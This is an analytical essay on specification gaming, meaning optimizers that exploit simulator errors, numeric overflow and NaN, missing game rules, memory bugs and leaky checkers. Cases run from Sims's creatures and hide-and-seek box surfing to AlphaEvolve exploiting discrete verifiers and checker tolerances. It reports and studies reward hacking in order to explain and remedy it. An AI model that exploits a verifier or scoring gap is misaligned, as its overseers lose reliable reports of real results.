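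Designers can reduce the gain in several ways, each with a drawback. Halving the step cuts the gain to a quarter but doubles the computing time. A softer spring returns less energy, but bodies sink further into the floor. Damping removes energy during each contact, but too much of it stops bodies from bouncing. Sims used instantaneous impulses for fast impacts and springs for slow ones. By 2001 the problem was part of the standard syllabus. The timetable in *Physically Based Modeling* (Witkin and Baraff, 2001), the notes for another SIGGRAPH course, includes a session on "penalty methods and the problem of stiffness".

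### Creatures that bounced on the error

When Sims selected for jumping, some creatures learned to knock the corners of two of their body parts together. Lehman and colleagues write that this triggered an error in collision detection and response, which "popped them airborne". In reality, two parts that strike each other push equally hard in opposite directions, so the blow cannot lift the body by itself. Some of Sims's other creatures swam by hitting themselves with their paddles, because of a bug in how the program conserved momentum.

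A penetration that the program detected late would explain the jumpers well. Corners are difficult for collision code because it is often unclear which way to push them apart, and a push in the wrong direction would worsen the overlap. But an ordinary coding mistake, such as a wrong sign, might produce the same behavior. The jumpers are therefore weaker evidence than the swimmers that agents rediscover a known numerical failure. Lehman and colleagues name the faulty method for the swimmers, but for the jumpers they name only the part of the program that contained the fault.

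The soft robots of Nick Cheney and his colleagues are better documented. An evolutionary search selected the robots for the distance they covered in the VoxCAD simulator. To save computing time, the program estimated how large a time step each robot could tolerate. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. The search then produced robots with only a few cells, which received long steps. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground within a single step. When the simulator pushed the cells out again, the robots gained free energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly along the floor.

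The estimate made some sense for vibrations inside a body, because a larger lattice of masses and springs can vibrate in faster patterns than a pair of masses can. But the floor is no softer for a small robot. The maximum energy gain per bounce grows with the square of the time step, so a robot that doubled its time step could gain up to four times as much extra energy from each landing.

Hiller and Lipson's published description of the simulator shows how close the designers were to the problem. They took the stiffness of the floor from the voxel in contact with it, because a stiffer floor would have forced shorter steps on the whole simulation, and they acknowledged that this allows "significant floor penetration in some cases". They justified such economies by the needs of automated design, which depends on a very large number of simulations. Their text also gives a safer rule for the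 time step, based on the stiffest bond in the body and the lighter of the masses that it connects, with no reference to the number of cells:

*h < 1/(2π·ω)*

Here *ω* is the highest natural frequency of any bond. If the floor's spring has about the same frequency, this rule keeps *kh²/m* below 0.026. A late landing could then add at most about 2.5 percent to the energy, which modest damping would absorb. The exploit evidently needed a step well above this limit.

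Cheney's team patched the system by increasing the damping on contact with the ground, raising the minimum robot size and changing how the time step was calculated. The damping and time step changes were standard remedies for this class of failure. Raising the minimum size is more of a local fix, since it keeps robots from reaching the bad setting without correcting it.

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) reports the main experiment without mentioning the vibrating robots. Each condition had 35 runs, in which 30 robots of up to 1,000 voxels evolved for 1,000 generations. Some conditions penalized size, so that a robot with 400 voxels kept only 60 percent of its distance score. Robots that evolved without such penalties used significantly more voxels than the others. The old exploit would have favored tiny bodies, so the researchers had presumably fixed it by then.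 Robots with one published gait, the "Jitter", do move by bouncing, but they typically have long bodies, and nothing in the paper suggests that the gait relies on a fault.

By the standards set out earlier, the floor-contact failure belongs to a known class, but the search reached it by a route that was new, at least to the designers. Cheney's team meant a body's shape to affect how far it travelled through the way it moved. In the faulty version, the number of cells also set the precision of the physics, so a robot could lower the precision of its own simulation by having fewer cells. The designers had written that rule themselves, so the link was visible in the code, but they hadn't thought of it as something a robot could use.

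Sims had published a general warning almost twenty years earlier that evolution would find energy leaks. But his warning was about errors in the physics, and following it would have meant checking the contact forces at the time step that the smallest robots received. Someone who tested only robots of ordinary size would have found nothing wrong.

Contact has remained difficult to simulate. In *SORS*, Mekkattu, Michelis and Katzschmann (2025) present a new simulator for soft robots and note that contact and large deformations still complicate numerical stability. Agents also continue to find weaknesses in how simulators handle contact. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents pushed a ramp through a wall, and agents in the more recent simulator Brax found a contact error.

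### Meeting an instability and profiting from it

An optimizer can run into a numerical failure without gaining anything from it. Taylor and Massey describe such a case in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*. In 1999 and early 2000 they rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine from MathEngine. They usually used a time step of 0.05 seconds, which is long for this purpose. A limb that swings back and forth three times a second goes through about a sixth of its cycle in one step.

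Taylor and Massey tried to limit the forces on the joints, but some creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to handle. Numerical errors accumulated until the creature "exploded". The engine's constraint solver, which computes the forces holding the joints together, failed to find a solution. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the body parts seemed to fly off in random directions.

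They responded with two checks. The engine gave warnings when such a failure was near, so they counted the warnings for each creature and stopped the simulation when there were too many. They also stopped any simulation that showed signs the creature had already exploded, such as very high velocities. A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable but slower, and a run with 300 creatures per generation already took four to eight hours.

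Taylor and Massey do not report that creatures won by exploding. Their scores mostly measured how far a creature's centre of mass had moved, so a well-timed explosion might have scored very highly if they had let it count. A simpler explanation for why the search kept running into explosions is that strong, fast movements are a good way to swim, even in a correct simulation, and are also the movements that a coarse time step handles worst. A search for speed would approach the engine's limits even if crossing them earned no reward. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to switch off the checks and see whether explosions spread through the population.

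There is no such doubt about Sims's swimmers and Cheney's robots, which moved by means of the error and lost that way of moving when the researchers removed it. An agent can use an error only if it is repeatable and small enough for the agent to survive. A creature that gains a little energy with each twitch can move by twitching repeatedly, but it can't take another stroke if the error scatters its parts.

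The biologist Thomas Ray used the same MathEngine software, but instead of applying a fitness formula, he chose the parents of each generation himself, according to which creatures he liked. Taylor and Massey report that he deliberately kept some whose parts briefly flew apart and then returned to their places, and rejected those that the engine could not put back together. The instability helped some creatures get chosen as parents because Ray enjoyed watching it.

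Taylor and Massey thought the problem was general. Their later experience with MathEngine's engine and others, including Havok, suggested that all of them became unstable in some situations, and they wrote that evolutionary algorithms would "almost inevitably" encounter such weaknesses. Direct testing could find them too. In 2000 the magazine *Game Developer* published a two-part review by Jeff Lander and Chris Hecker that tested the stability of MathEngine, Havok and a third engine, Ipion, in various situations.

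The checks that Taylor and Massey added work against explosions in general, including those in creatures that nobody has seen yet. They would do much less against the exploits that score highest. A velocity limit catches a limb that shoots off, but a robot that vibrates along the floor somewhat faster than it should may never exceed the limit. To catch that robot, the program would have to compare the energy the robot gains with the work its muscles have done.

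## Number limits and unchecked inputs

Even with a perfect integrator and collision code, a simulator has to store every position, force and score in a fixed number of bits, and some results don't fit. The outcome depends on the type of number and whether the code checks for this. In each of two well-known exploits from 1997, a program accepted a value that its programmers had never expected.

### When a number does not fit

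A signed 16-bit integer holds whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If a program adds 1 to 32,767, most processors return −32,768, because the next bit pattern represents the lowest number. This is called wraparound. Mechanical mileage counters do the same in decimal, and so does the score counter of the Atari game Q*bert after 99,999. A wrapped result is seldom zero. In an unsigned 16-bit integer, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 65,535, the number 70,000 becomes 4,464, and only exact multiples of 65,536 become zero.

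Floating-point numbers are stored like scientific notation, with a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 decimal digits. It can't represent 0.1 exactly, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Such rounding errors are tiny, though Sims expected his creatures to exploit even these. A small number can also be lost when it is added to a large one. Around 10¹⁶, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ changes nothing, and subtracting 10¹⁶ again leaves 0 instead of 1.

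The largest floating-point number in this format is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A result that overflows this limit, such as 10²⁰⁰ multiplied by itself, becomes a special value, infinity, instead of wrapping around. Results that have no meaning, such as zero divided by zero or infinity minus infinity, become another special value, NaN ("not a number"). Adding anything to NaN gives NaN. Any test of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to another number is false, so a scoring rule such as "if the force is above the limit, add a penalty" adds no penalty when the force is NaN.

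### The aircraft that stopped without effort

In 1997 the software engineer Robert Feldt used evolution to write programs that brake a landing aircraft. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program controls how hard the drums are braked. Nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, though Feldt had expected a slow search. Lehman and colleagues explain that the programs called for a force so large that it overflowed the calculation. Because numbers too large to store "roll over to zero", the simulator sometimes recorded no force on the aircraft or its pilot.

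Their heading for the story refers to floating-point overflow, but rolling over is a behaviour of integers. Feldt's papers describe the software in enough detail to check which kind of number was involved. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes controllers that calculated in floating point and ran inside a simulator ported from C to Java. A controller chose the brake pressure once every 10 metres of cable. The score added up penalties, for example for a cable force above 360 kilonewtons or a deceleration above 2.8 *g*, and a perfect program scored zero.

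In Java, a floating-point force that overflows becomes infinite and so exceeds every limit, which should have led to heavy penalties. Integer wraparound could have produced a zero if some part of the simulator stored forces as integers, but only when the force was an exact multiple of the wrapping range.

The 1998 paper doesn't mention the exploit, and neither does Feldt (1999), *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, which uses the same simulator. Feldt (2002) explains it in a technical report on software testing, *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms*. According to the report, the evolved programs returned NaN in a specific state of the simulation. The simulator did not handle exceptional values from the controllers, so it let them reach the goal without using any energy. Feldt does not mention an overflow.

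Feldt's 2002 account is probably the better record. He wrote it much closer to the event, it gives the exact value, and it fits the software he had described. However, he also co-authored the 2018 collection, so the overflow version may come from him too.

The two versions may also describe different steps in the same failure. In the published runs, controllers could use division in every setting and the exponential function in half of them. The exponential function overflows to infinity for inputs above about 710. Subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN, which Java turns into 0 when converting it to an integer. The recorded force could also have been zero for a simpler reason. If the simulator stored the largest force so far, starting from zero, and replaced it only when a new force was larger, the record would have stayed at zero because NaN never counts as larger. Feldt does not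 give the faulty line of code, so this is a guess.

The whole population soon used the exploit. Feldt found the fault easily once he traced a single simulated landing. He repaired it, checked the simulator for similar faults and restarted the experiment. In 1998 he published 80 runs without the exploit, each with 1,000 programs over 200 generations. The best program still failed on 392 of 10,000 test landings, and the worst failed on 3,609. Feldt concluded in his 2002 doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability*, that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

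A range check on the brake pressure would have stopped the exploit, but only if it was written to reject NaN. A check that rejects any pressure below zero or above the maximum lets NaN through, because both comparisons are false. A check that accepts a pressure only if it is at least zero and at most the maximum rejects NaN for the same reason. The two checks give the same result for every ordinary number, so tests that used only ordinary numbers would not reveal the difference.

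### A move too far away to store

Also in 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most submitted conventional search programs, but one entry was an evolved neural network adapted from earlier work on Othello. Lehman and colleagues report that it won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so forfeited the match.

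The network could output such squares because its output units applied an exponential function, which let a few units cover a very wide range of coordinates. A unit that receives an input of 5 outputs *e*⁵, or about 148, while an input of 10 gives about 22,026. A board that stretches 148 squares in both directions has about 22,000 cells, and one that stretches 22,026 squares has about 485 million. An opponent that stored every cell of the larger board at one byte each would need 485 megabytes, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997. Doubling a unit's input is therefore enough to turn a harmless move into one that exhausts the opponent's memory, and mutations can easily do that.

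The opposing programs accepted coordinates of any size. Rejecting a distant move would have broken the rules, because every square of an infinite board is a legal move. The organisers could have set a maximum distance, or the students could have stored only the occupied squares. Storing a move this way takes two coordinates however far away it is, so the distant opening would only have wasted a turn.

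The students had described a game in which a move affects play through its position on the board. This move acted through the opponent's memory instead, so it used a novel channel. Feldt's programs used the channel he intended, the brake pressure, but returned a value for it that he had not considered.

### How old these failures were

Both exploits fit categories in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws maintained by MITRE, an American research organisation. The tic-tac-toe crash matches CWE-400, uncontrolled resource consumption, and the missing limit on coordinates matches CWE-20, improper input validation. Feldt's exploit also belongs under CWE-20 if the cause was an unhandled NaN. If the popular account is correct, it would instead belong under CWE-190, integer overflow or wraparound.

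These matches are limited evidence, because nearly any exploit involves some input that the program should have refused. MITRE advises against using CWE-20 or CWE-400 where a more specific entry fits, because people have applied both too loosely. One such entry, CWE-789, covers memory allocation with an excessive size value and describes the tic-tac-toe crash almost exactly. The catalogue also dates only from 2006, so it can't show what programmers knew in 1997.

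Older documents describe these classes of flaw. In their 1946 plan for an early computer, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann discussed how programmers would scale their numbers to keep results within range. In a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force, James Anderson described how a user could overwrite parts of an operating system that failed to check the addresses it received. Virgil Gligor published a paper in 1983 on denial of service, where one user's demands leave a system unable to serve others. The 1985 IEEE 754 standard for floating-point arithmetic defined infinity and NaN, including the rules for comparing them. These may not be the first descriptions of each class, but all of them came more than a decade before the two exploits.

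On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after ignition. Its guidance software had tried to convert a 64-bit floating-point number, related to the rocket's horizontal speed, into a signed 16-bit integer, but the number was too large. The conversion raised an error instead of wrapping around, no code handled the error, and both the main guidance unit and its backup shut down. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the value had always fitted. The engineers had protected only some of the conversions, partly to save computing time, and left out those whose values they believed could not get so large.

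The Ariane 5 failure and Feldt's case have more in common than an overflow. In both, one component passed on a value that another component's programmers had assumed impossible, and no code handled it. But the rocket's software stopped, while Feldt's simulator kept running and gave a perfect score.

### Searches that exploit a numerical checker

The same failures now occur in AI-assisted mathematics, where a search proposes an object, such as a function or an arrangement of points, and a program checks and scores it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited artifacts of the experimental set-up. These included leaky verifiers, which checked only a discrete version of a global condition such as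 positivity.

Suppose a function must not be negative anywhere between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (*x* − 0.5)(*x* − 0.6) passes because it is zero at 0.5 and 0.6 and positive at the other nine points, but at 0.55 it is −0.0025. The checker misses this dip for the same reason that a simulator misses a collision between time steps. A finer grid reduces how far the function could dip below zero between test points, but ruling out a dip requires an argument that covers the whole interval.

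A search can exploit a checker's tolerance even if the checks have no gaps. A checker for circle packings has to allow tiny overlaps, since rounding would otherwise make it reject circles that exactly touch. If it allows overlaps of up to one millionth, a search that packs 26 circles into a square can enlarge every radius by half a millionth and add 0.000013 to the sum of the radii. That gain is negligible in practice but enough to fake a record decided at the fifth decimal place.

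One remedy is to limit what the search reports. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives an illustrative set-up in which the evolved program proposes only the centres and the checker computes the radius. The program therefore cannot report an inflated radius, although the checker's own rounding remains. The checker also rejects malformed outputs and may subtract a small penalty for numerical instability.

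*NeuralCert* (2026) describes a more specific failure in a system that searches for extremal mathematical constructions. A fast floating-point stage chooses the coefficients of a construction, and an exact engine then certifies the result. During development, one of the two quantities the fast stage calculated was noise. A pruning routine, which removes parts of a construction that seem to contribute nothing, dropped 48 channels. The exact engine then certified the remaining coefficients, which were worthless.

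The pruner was a simple optimizer that used the score to decide what to keep, and because the score was noise, it had no basis for keeping anything. The developers added a test that compares the floating-point stage with exact formulas for a special case, at the large problem sizes *k* = 200 and *k* = 500. They also added an interlock that compares the predicted score with the one from the original search before any exact work begins. The episode is smaller than the AlphaEvolve cases, but it shows that exact arithmetic at the end of a process doesn't repair a bad choice made earlier.

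### What exact arithmetic removes

A program that uses exact arithmetic stores 0.1 as the fraction 1/10 and lets whole numbers grow to any length, so it never rounds values or wraps them around. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses exact arithmetic as a final safeguard. The work of multiplying two large *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power *ω*. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimization program that ran for about five hours on one GPU and returned an upper bound on *ω*. It kept versions that returned smaller bounds, so an arithmetic error that lowered the bound would have counted as progress.

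The researchers therefore rounded the final solution to fractions and recalculated everything from those fractions. Logarithms are usually not fractions, so they replaced each one with a fraction that errs in the safe direction. For example, if a proof fails when ln 2 is too high, 693/1000 is a safe substitute because it is slightly below the true value of about 0.69315. Any remaining error can only make the bound weaker than necessary.

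*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which presents a counterexample about the machine-learning method AdaBoost, applies a similar rule to intervals. Whenever its program rounds the ends of an interval, it rounds them outwards so that the true value stays inside. Before each division, the program checks that the denominator cannot be zero, which prevents one cause of NaN.

Exact fractions can use a lot of memory. Squaring a fraction roughly doubles its number of digits, so a one-digit numerator squared 30 times can have several hundred million digits or more. A search that can choose its own inputs could exhaust the checker's memory this way, much as the tic-tac-toe player exhausted its opponents' memory. A limit on size or running time prevents this if the program counts a candidate that exceeds the limit as a failure.

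Exact arithmetic also doesn't help if the program checks the wrong condition. With fractions, the checker evaluates (*x* − 0.5)(*x* − 0.6) exactly at all eleven test points, and the expression still passes. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* uses a second implementation in a different algebra system to guard against software errors, but both implementations follow the same mathematical specification, so a mistake in it would affect both. The paper therefore pairs each of the sixteen computer-checked statements with the lemma that uses it, so that a human reader can compare them.

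## Exploits that are not numerical: missing rules, program logic and physical hardware

Sims's twitching swimmers and Cheney's vibrating robots would have lost their free energy if their simulators had used infinitely short time steps and exact arithmetic. Many other exploits would still have worked, because the computer was correctly carrying out incomplete or wrong instructions. These cases are a harder test of whether agents find new kinds of flaw, since some of them rely on something the designers left out of their description of the system. They range from a missing rule in a game to circuits that picked up signals from the surrounding room.

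### Ramps and boxes in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a world built on MuJoCo. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and some fixed walls. An agent could push itself horizontally, turn, grab an object, or lock an object so that the other team could not move it. A game lasted 240 steps, and the seekers had to stand still for the first 96. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Neither team received a reward for touching the objects.

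In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the play area had no edge. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders picked up a wall, held it between themselves and the seekers, and ran away forever. The researchers added outer walls and a 10-point penalty for leaving an 18-metre square.

Within those limits, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes after about 25 million games. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and after 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. Some hiders got rid of a ramp altogether by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle, which sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

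The vanishing ramp was a contact failure of the kind described earlier. A check that every object is still inside the play area would detect a missing ramp, whatever the cause.

Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end with the locked ramps, but after about 380 million games the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb from the ramp onto the box, and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The researchers call this box surfing. It works because an agent can apply a force to itself even when it is off the ground, and if it is gripping the box underneath it, the box moves too.

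A person standing on a box can't drive it steadily across the floor this way, because their feet push the box backwards as hard as the box pushes them forwards. In the simulation, the "move" action added a force *F* to the agent and no opposite force to anything else. For an agent on the floor this makes no difference, since the opposite force would act on the floor, which doesn't move. For an agent of mass *m* gripping a box of mass *M*, with friction *f* between box and floor, the two accelerate together at

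*a = (F − f)/(m + M)*

whenever *F* is greater than *f*. Shortening the time step doesn't change this formula.

Box surfing was possible because the game that OpenAI had built on top of MuJoCo lacked the rule that an agent can only push itself along by pushing against something. Dharna and colleagues call surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but MuJoCo correctly computed the effect of the force it was given. Baker and colleagues count surfing among the six strategies that make up their main result, but they also list it among the "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment" that they would like to prevent.

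In Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, Baker says the team did not expect box surfing, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. But game developers have long known that a character who can push itself in mid-air will do things a real body can't. Players of Half-Life 2, released in 2004, had already used a similar trick to fly by standing on an object while carrying it. Either a check for contact with the ground or an opposite force on whatever the agent was standing on would have stopped box surfing. The designers had described boxes as things that agents move around and hide behind. Riding them was a new use, but it combined only actions and objects that the designers had included.

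After about 458 million games, the hiders were defending themselves by locking every box before they built a shelter. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. Smaller teams often ran out of time, so the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they had learned this defence.

### Two bugs in an Atari game

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one, while being chased by a snake called Coily. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, applied a very simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s to the Atari 2600 version. In each generation the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, let each copy play, and combined the best 50 into the next network. The networks received only images of the screen.

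One network learned to wait until Coily was beside it and then jump off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, which earned points, and the network repeated this indefinitely. The accounts differ on why this didn't end the game. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent lost a life each time but scored enough to earn another. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, write that a known bug kept the game from counting the jump as a lost life.

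Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a fan-made list of the game's bugs, supports the later account. It describes a trick in which a player with Coily close behind jumps off the top of the pyramid to the right without losing a life. A patient player could score more than 100,000 this way without leaving the first pyramid. The network jumped off to the left from a different cube, and the list has a separate entry for that version. So the algorithm found a new instance of a bug that players had already found in the same game.

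The second exploit began after the agent had completed the first level. The game should have moved on to the next level, but the cubes started to blink, and the agent hopped around collecting points until its time ran out. According to Lehman and colleagues, this raised the best published score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. In 22 of 30 test games with the same network, however, small differences at the start made the exploit fail, and the score stayed low.

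Lehman and colleagues add that even the game's original developers didn't know about this bug, but note that those developers had worked on a different version. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade game. He said he was not familiar with the Atari port's code and doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way. That he didn't know about the bug is therefore not evidence of what the port's own programmers knew.

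The BBC also reported that no human player was believed to have found the bug, but at least two players remembered seeing it. One, in a forum thread started by LS650 (2018), had seen it once on a real console and never worked out how he had triggered it. Another, in a thread started by mckafka99 (2018), had seen it often enough to be sure it was a fault in the game. He connected it with moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus while Coily was still on the board. He usually died soon afterwards and never noticed the extra points. Both wrote after the news had come out, so hindsight may have affected their memories. In early April 2018, a third player reported that he had reproduced the glitch on his own console by pausing for a split second after finishing the level and then moving.

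In 2020 a player called ChildOfCv proposed a cause in the thread that LS650 had started. The game stores the horizontal positions of falling objects in a list that covers every row of the pyramid except the top one, where nothing ever lands. The next byte of memory holds the timer that counts down the bonus at the end of a level. A separate, known bug sometimes makes Coily move two squares at once. If this happens when he is just above the bottom row, he lands in a seventh row that doesn't exist. The program then writes his position just past the end of the list, overwriting the timer. Because it keeps doing this, the timer never reaches zero and the level never ends.

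ChildOfCv called this "just theory" and had not confirmed it by inspecting the console's memory. If the theory is right, the flaw is an out-of-bounds write, where a program stores a value beyond the end of the space set aside for it. Anderson had already described a version of this flaw in his 1972 study of computer security, before the port came out in 1983. Checking the row number before writing would fix it, but on a console with 128 bytes of working memory, programmers had good reason to leave out checks that seemed unnecessary.

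The flaw belongs to a known class, but the route to it was new and much stranger. As the designers described the game, a player scores by changing the colours of cubes and avoiding or defeating enemies. Here the player stopped a clock by leading a snake into a row that did not exist. The search found this exploit without representing memory or timers.

### Gaps between the parts of a program

Some exploits can't be classified because the published accounts give too little detail. NERO, a video game released in 2005, had players train evolving robots by building obstacle courses for them. Lehman and colleagues report that during development the robots evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up walls. The developers traced it to a "little-known bug" in Torque, the game's commercial engine, and fixed it.

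Somebody evidently knew about the bug, but Lehman and colleagues don't explain how it worked. The wiggle may have forced the robots slightly into the wall, so that the engine pushed them out in the wrong direction, which would put NERO among the contact failures. The bug may equally have been a mistake in how the engine determined what counts as ground.

The cause is clearer in an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe with NetHack, a text-based dungeon game. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of games, far more often than earlier methods, but it did so by staying on the first level. There it killed and ate a yellow mold and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes each monster look like another one chosen at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. The scoring code checked which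 symbol was next to the agent on the screen, so it recorded a success.

The goal was sensible, but the code checked whether the agent had met it by reading the display, when it should have read the game's internal record of which monster was which. Programmers know this type of mistake well. Earlier agents had trained on the same task without finding the trick. The researchers suspected that their agent found it because a language model had helped to shape its rewards, which led it to explore more of the game.

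In the StarCraft II experiment mentioned earlier, the agents exploited a gap between the game and the code researchers had written to control its units. The code let learning agents command the units in a small battle, one agent per unit, but only within part of the map. The units learned to leave that area so that StarCraft's built-in computer player would fight for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that rewards had been rising and the team thought training was going as planned until they watched the units.

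A unit's position affected the battle through distance and range of fire, as the researchers had described, but it also determined who commanded the unit. Neither program was faulty on its own. StarCraft's computer player is supposed to command units that nobody else commands, and the added code was supposed to stop at a boundary. Security engineers have a general rule for such cases, the principle of fail-safe defaults (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), under which a system refuses anything that has not been explicitly permitted. Under that rule, units outside the boundary would have stood still. The researchers' own change to the boundary rules had a similar effect.

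### A game learned by a neural network

People wrote the code of all these worlds, so somewhere in each there was a line that someone could have corrected. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), whose account Dharna and colleagues quote at length, trained an agent in a world without such lines. They used a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs and the player has to dodge them. One neural network compressed each image from the game into a short list of numbers, *z*. A second network, called M, learned to predict the next list from the current one, the player's action *a*, and a memory *h* of what had happened so far:

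*P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ, hₜ)*

Sampling repeatedly from these predictions produces an imitation of Doom that runs without the original program. Ha and Schmidhuber then used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside the imitation.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from shooting. Even when a fireball had begun to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving a certain way. No movement does this in the real game, so the skill was useless there.

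In an ordinary game program, a fireball has its own code, and the player's movements affect it only where a programmer has allowed them to. M predicts the monsters, the fireballs and the player together in a single calculation that takes the player's action as an input, so every action can slightly influence every part of the predicted scene. Training on recorded games keeps that influence roughly correct in situations like the recorded ones, but nothing constrains it elsewhere. The controller also received M's memory *h* as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

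*World Models* calls the Doom exploit an "adversarial policy", which links it to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered so that a learned model gets them wrong. The best-known ones, which Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013, are photographs with changes too small for a person to see that make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer. The Doom exploit has the same basic cause. A learned model is accurate on the sort of data it was trained on, and a search that scores higher when the model is wrong will move towards those errors.

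An adversarial photograph, however, is almost identical to a normal one, while the Doom agent, by Ha and Schmidhuber's account, usually reached situations unlike the training data. The agent also couldn't alter the model's input directly and had to reach those situations through a series of legal moves. In both respects, the case is closer to that of the carbon atoms that piled up on a single point, where a search applied an energy formula to arrangements outside those physicists had fitted it to.

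Researchers who train agents on learned models already called this problem model bias well before 2018. In 2011 Deisenroth and Rasmussen published PILCO, a method that reduced model bias by estimating the model's uncertainty and accounting for it when choosing actions. The exploit therefore belongs to a known class, whether we classify it as an adversarial example or as model bias.

The remedies were only partial. Ha and Schmidhuber made M's predictions more random so that the controller couldn't rely on any particular error. With very little randomness, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 that random moves achieved. With much more randomness, it survived for 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. But too much randomness makes the imitation so hard that the agent learns less.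 Nobody has a method that removes such errors from learned models altogether.

Whether the channel was new depends on whether we go by the rules of Doom or the formula for M. Under the rules of Doom, a player can't put out a fireball by stepping sideways. But in Ha and Schmidhuber's own formula for M, the action is an input to everything that happens next, so they had in effect described the channel without realising what an agent could do with it.

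### Circuits that used their surroundings

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array. Software can change the functions and connections of the many small cells that make up such a chip. The circuit had to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone using 100 cells. The evolutionary algorithm loaded each candidate design onto the chip and scored how well its output separated the two tones. After 5,000 generations the circuit separated them perfectly.

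Lehman and colleagues report that Thompson's circuit worked only at temperatures close to those in his laboratory and relied on peculiarities of that particular chip. He switched off some cells that had no wired connection to the working part of the circuit, expecting no effect, but the circuit performed worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", which suggests that nobody established the exact mechanism. The cells may also have affected each other through their shared power supply.

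Designers of digital chips treat a cell as a box that outputs 0 or 1 depending only on its inputs. Each cell is made of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, disturb their neighbours slightly and shift with temperature. Engineers make the simple description nearly true by spacing the wires, limiting the speed, and using a clock, a regular pulse that gives the voltages time to settle before any cell reads them. Thompson left out the clock because he wanted to see what evolution would do with the chip's full physical behaviour. So he had chosen to set aside the simple description, although he hadn't predicted which physical effects the circuit would use.

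Jon Bird and Paul Layzell (2002), whose account Dharna and colleagues quote, had a similar aim. They wanted to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave with no input signal. They used a board of programmable switches that could connect transistors in many ways. An engineer would normally set an oscillator's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor. The product of their values is the time constant, which must be about 6.4 millionths of a second for a simple 25-kilohertz circuit. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors to force the search towards an unconventional design.

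The score rewarded a circuit for producing any signal, even noise, then for getting close to the target frequency, and then for holding that frequency steady. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed its output jumping rapidly between frequencies. The circuit was a radio receiver, not an oscillator. It used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory.

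The scoring had made this easier by giving some credit for any signal, so a circuit that merely amplified noise scored higher than one that did nothing. Each measurement lasted only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kilohertz, and a stray signal had to stay steady only that long to look like a success. A longer measurement would have exposed the fluctuations.

The physics in both cases was old. Faraday showed in 1831 that a changing current in one wire can produce a current in another, and chip designers have to limit such coupling in every product. The US Federal Communications Commission adopted limits on interference from computers in 1979, after complaints about radio and television reception. Standard remedies also existed. A closed metal box around Bird and Layzell's board would have kept the radio signals out. Thompson could have scored each design on several chips at different temperatures.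 He did so in later work and obtained circuits that tolerated differences in both chip and temperature.

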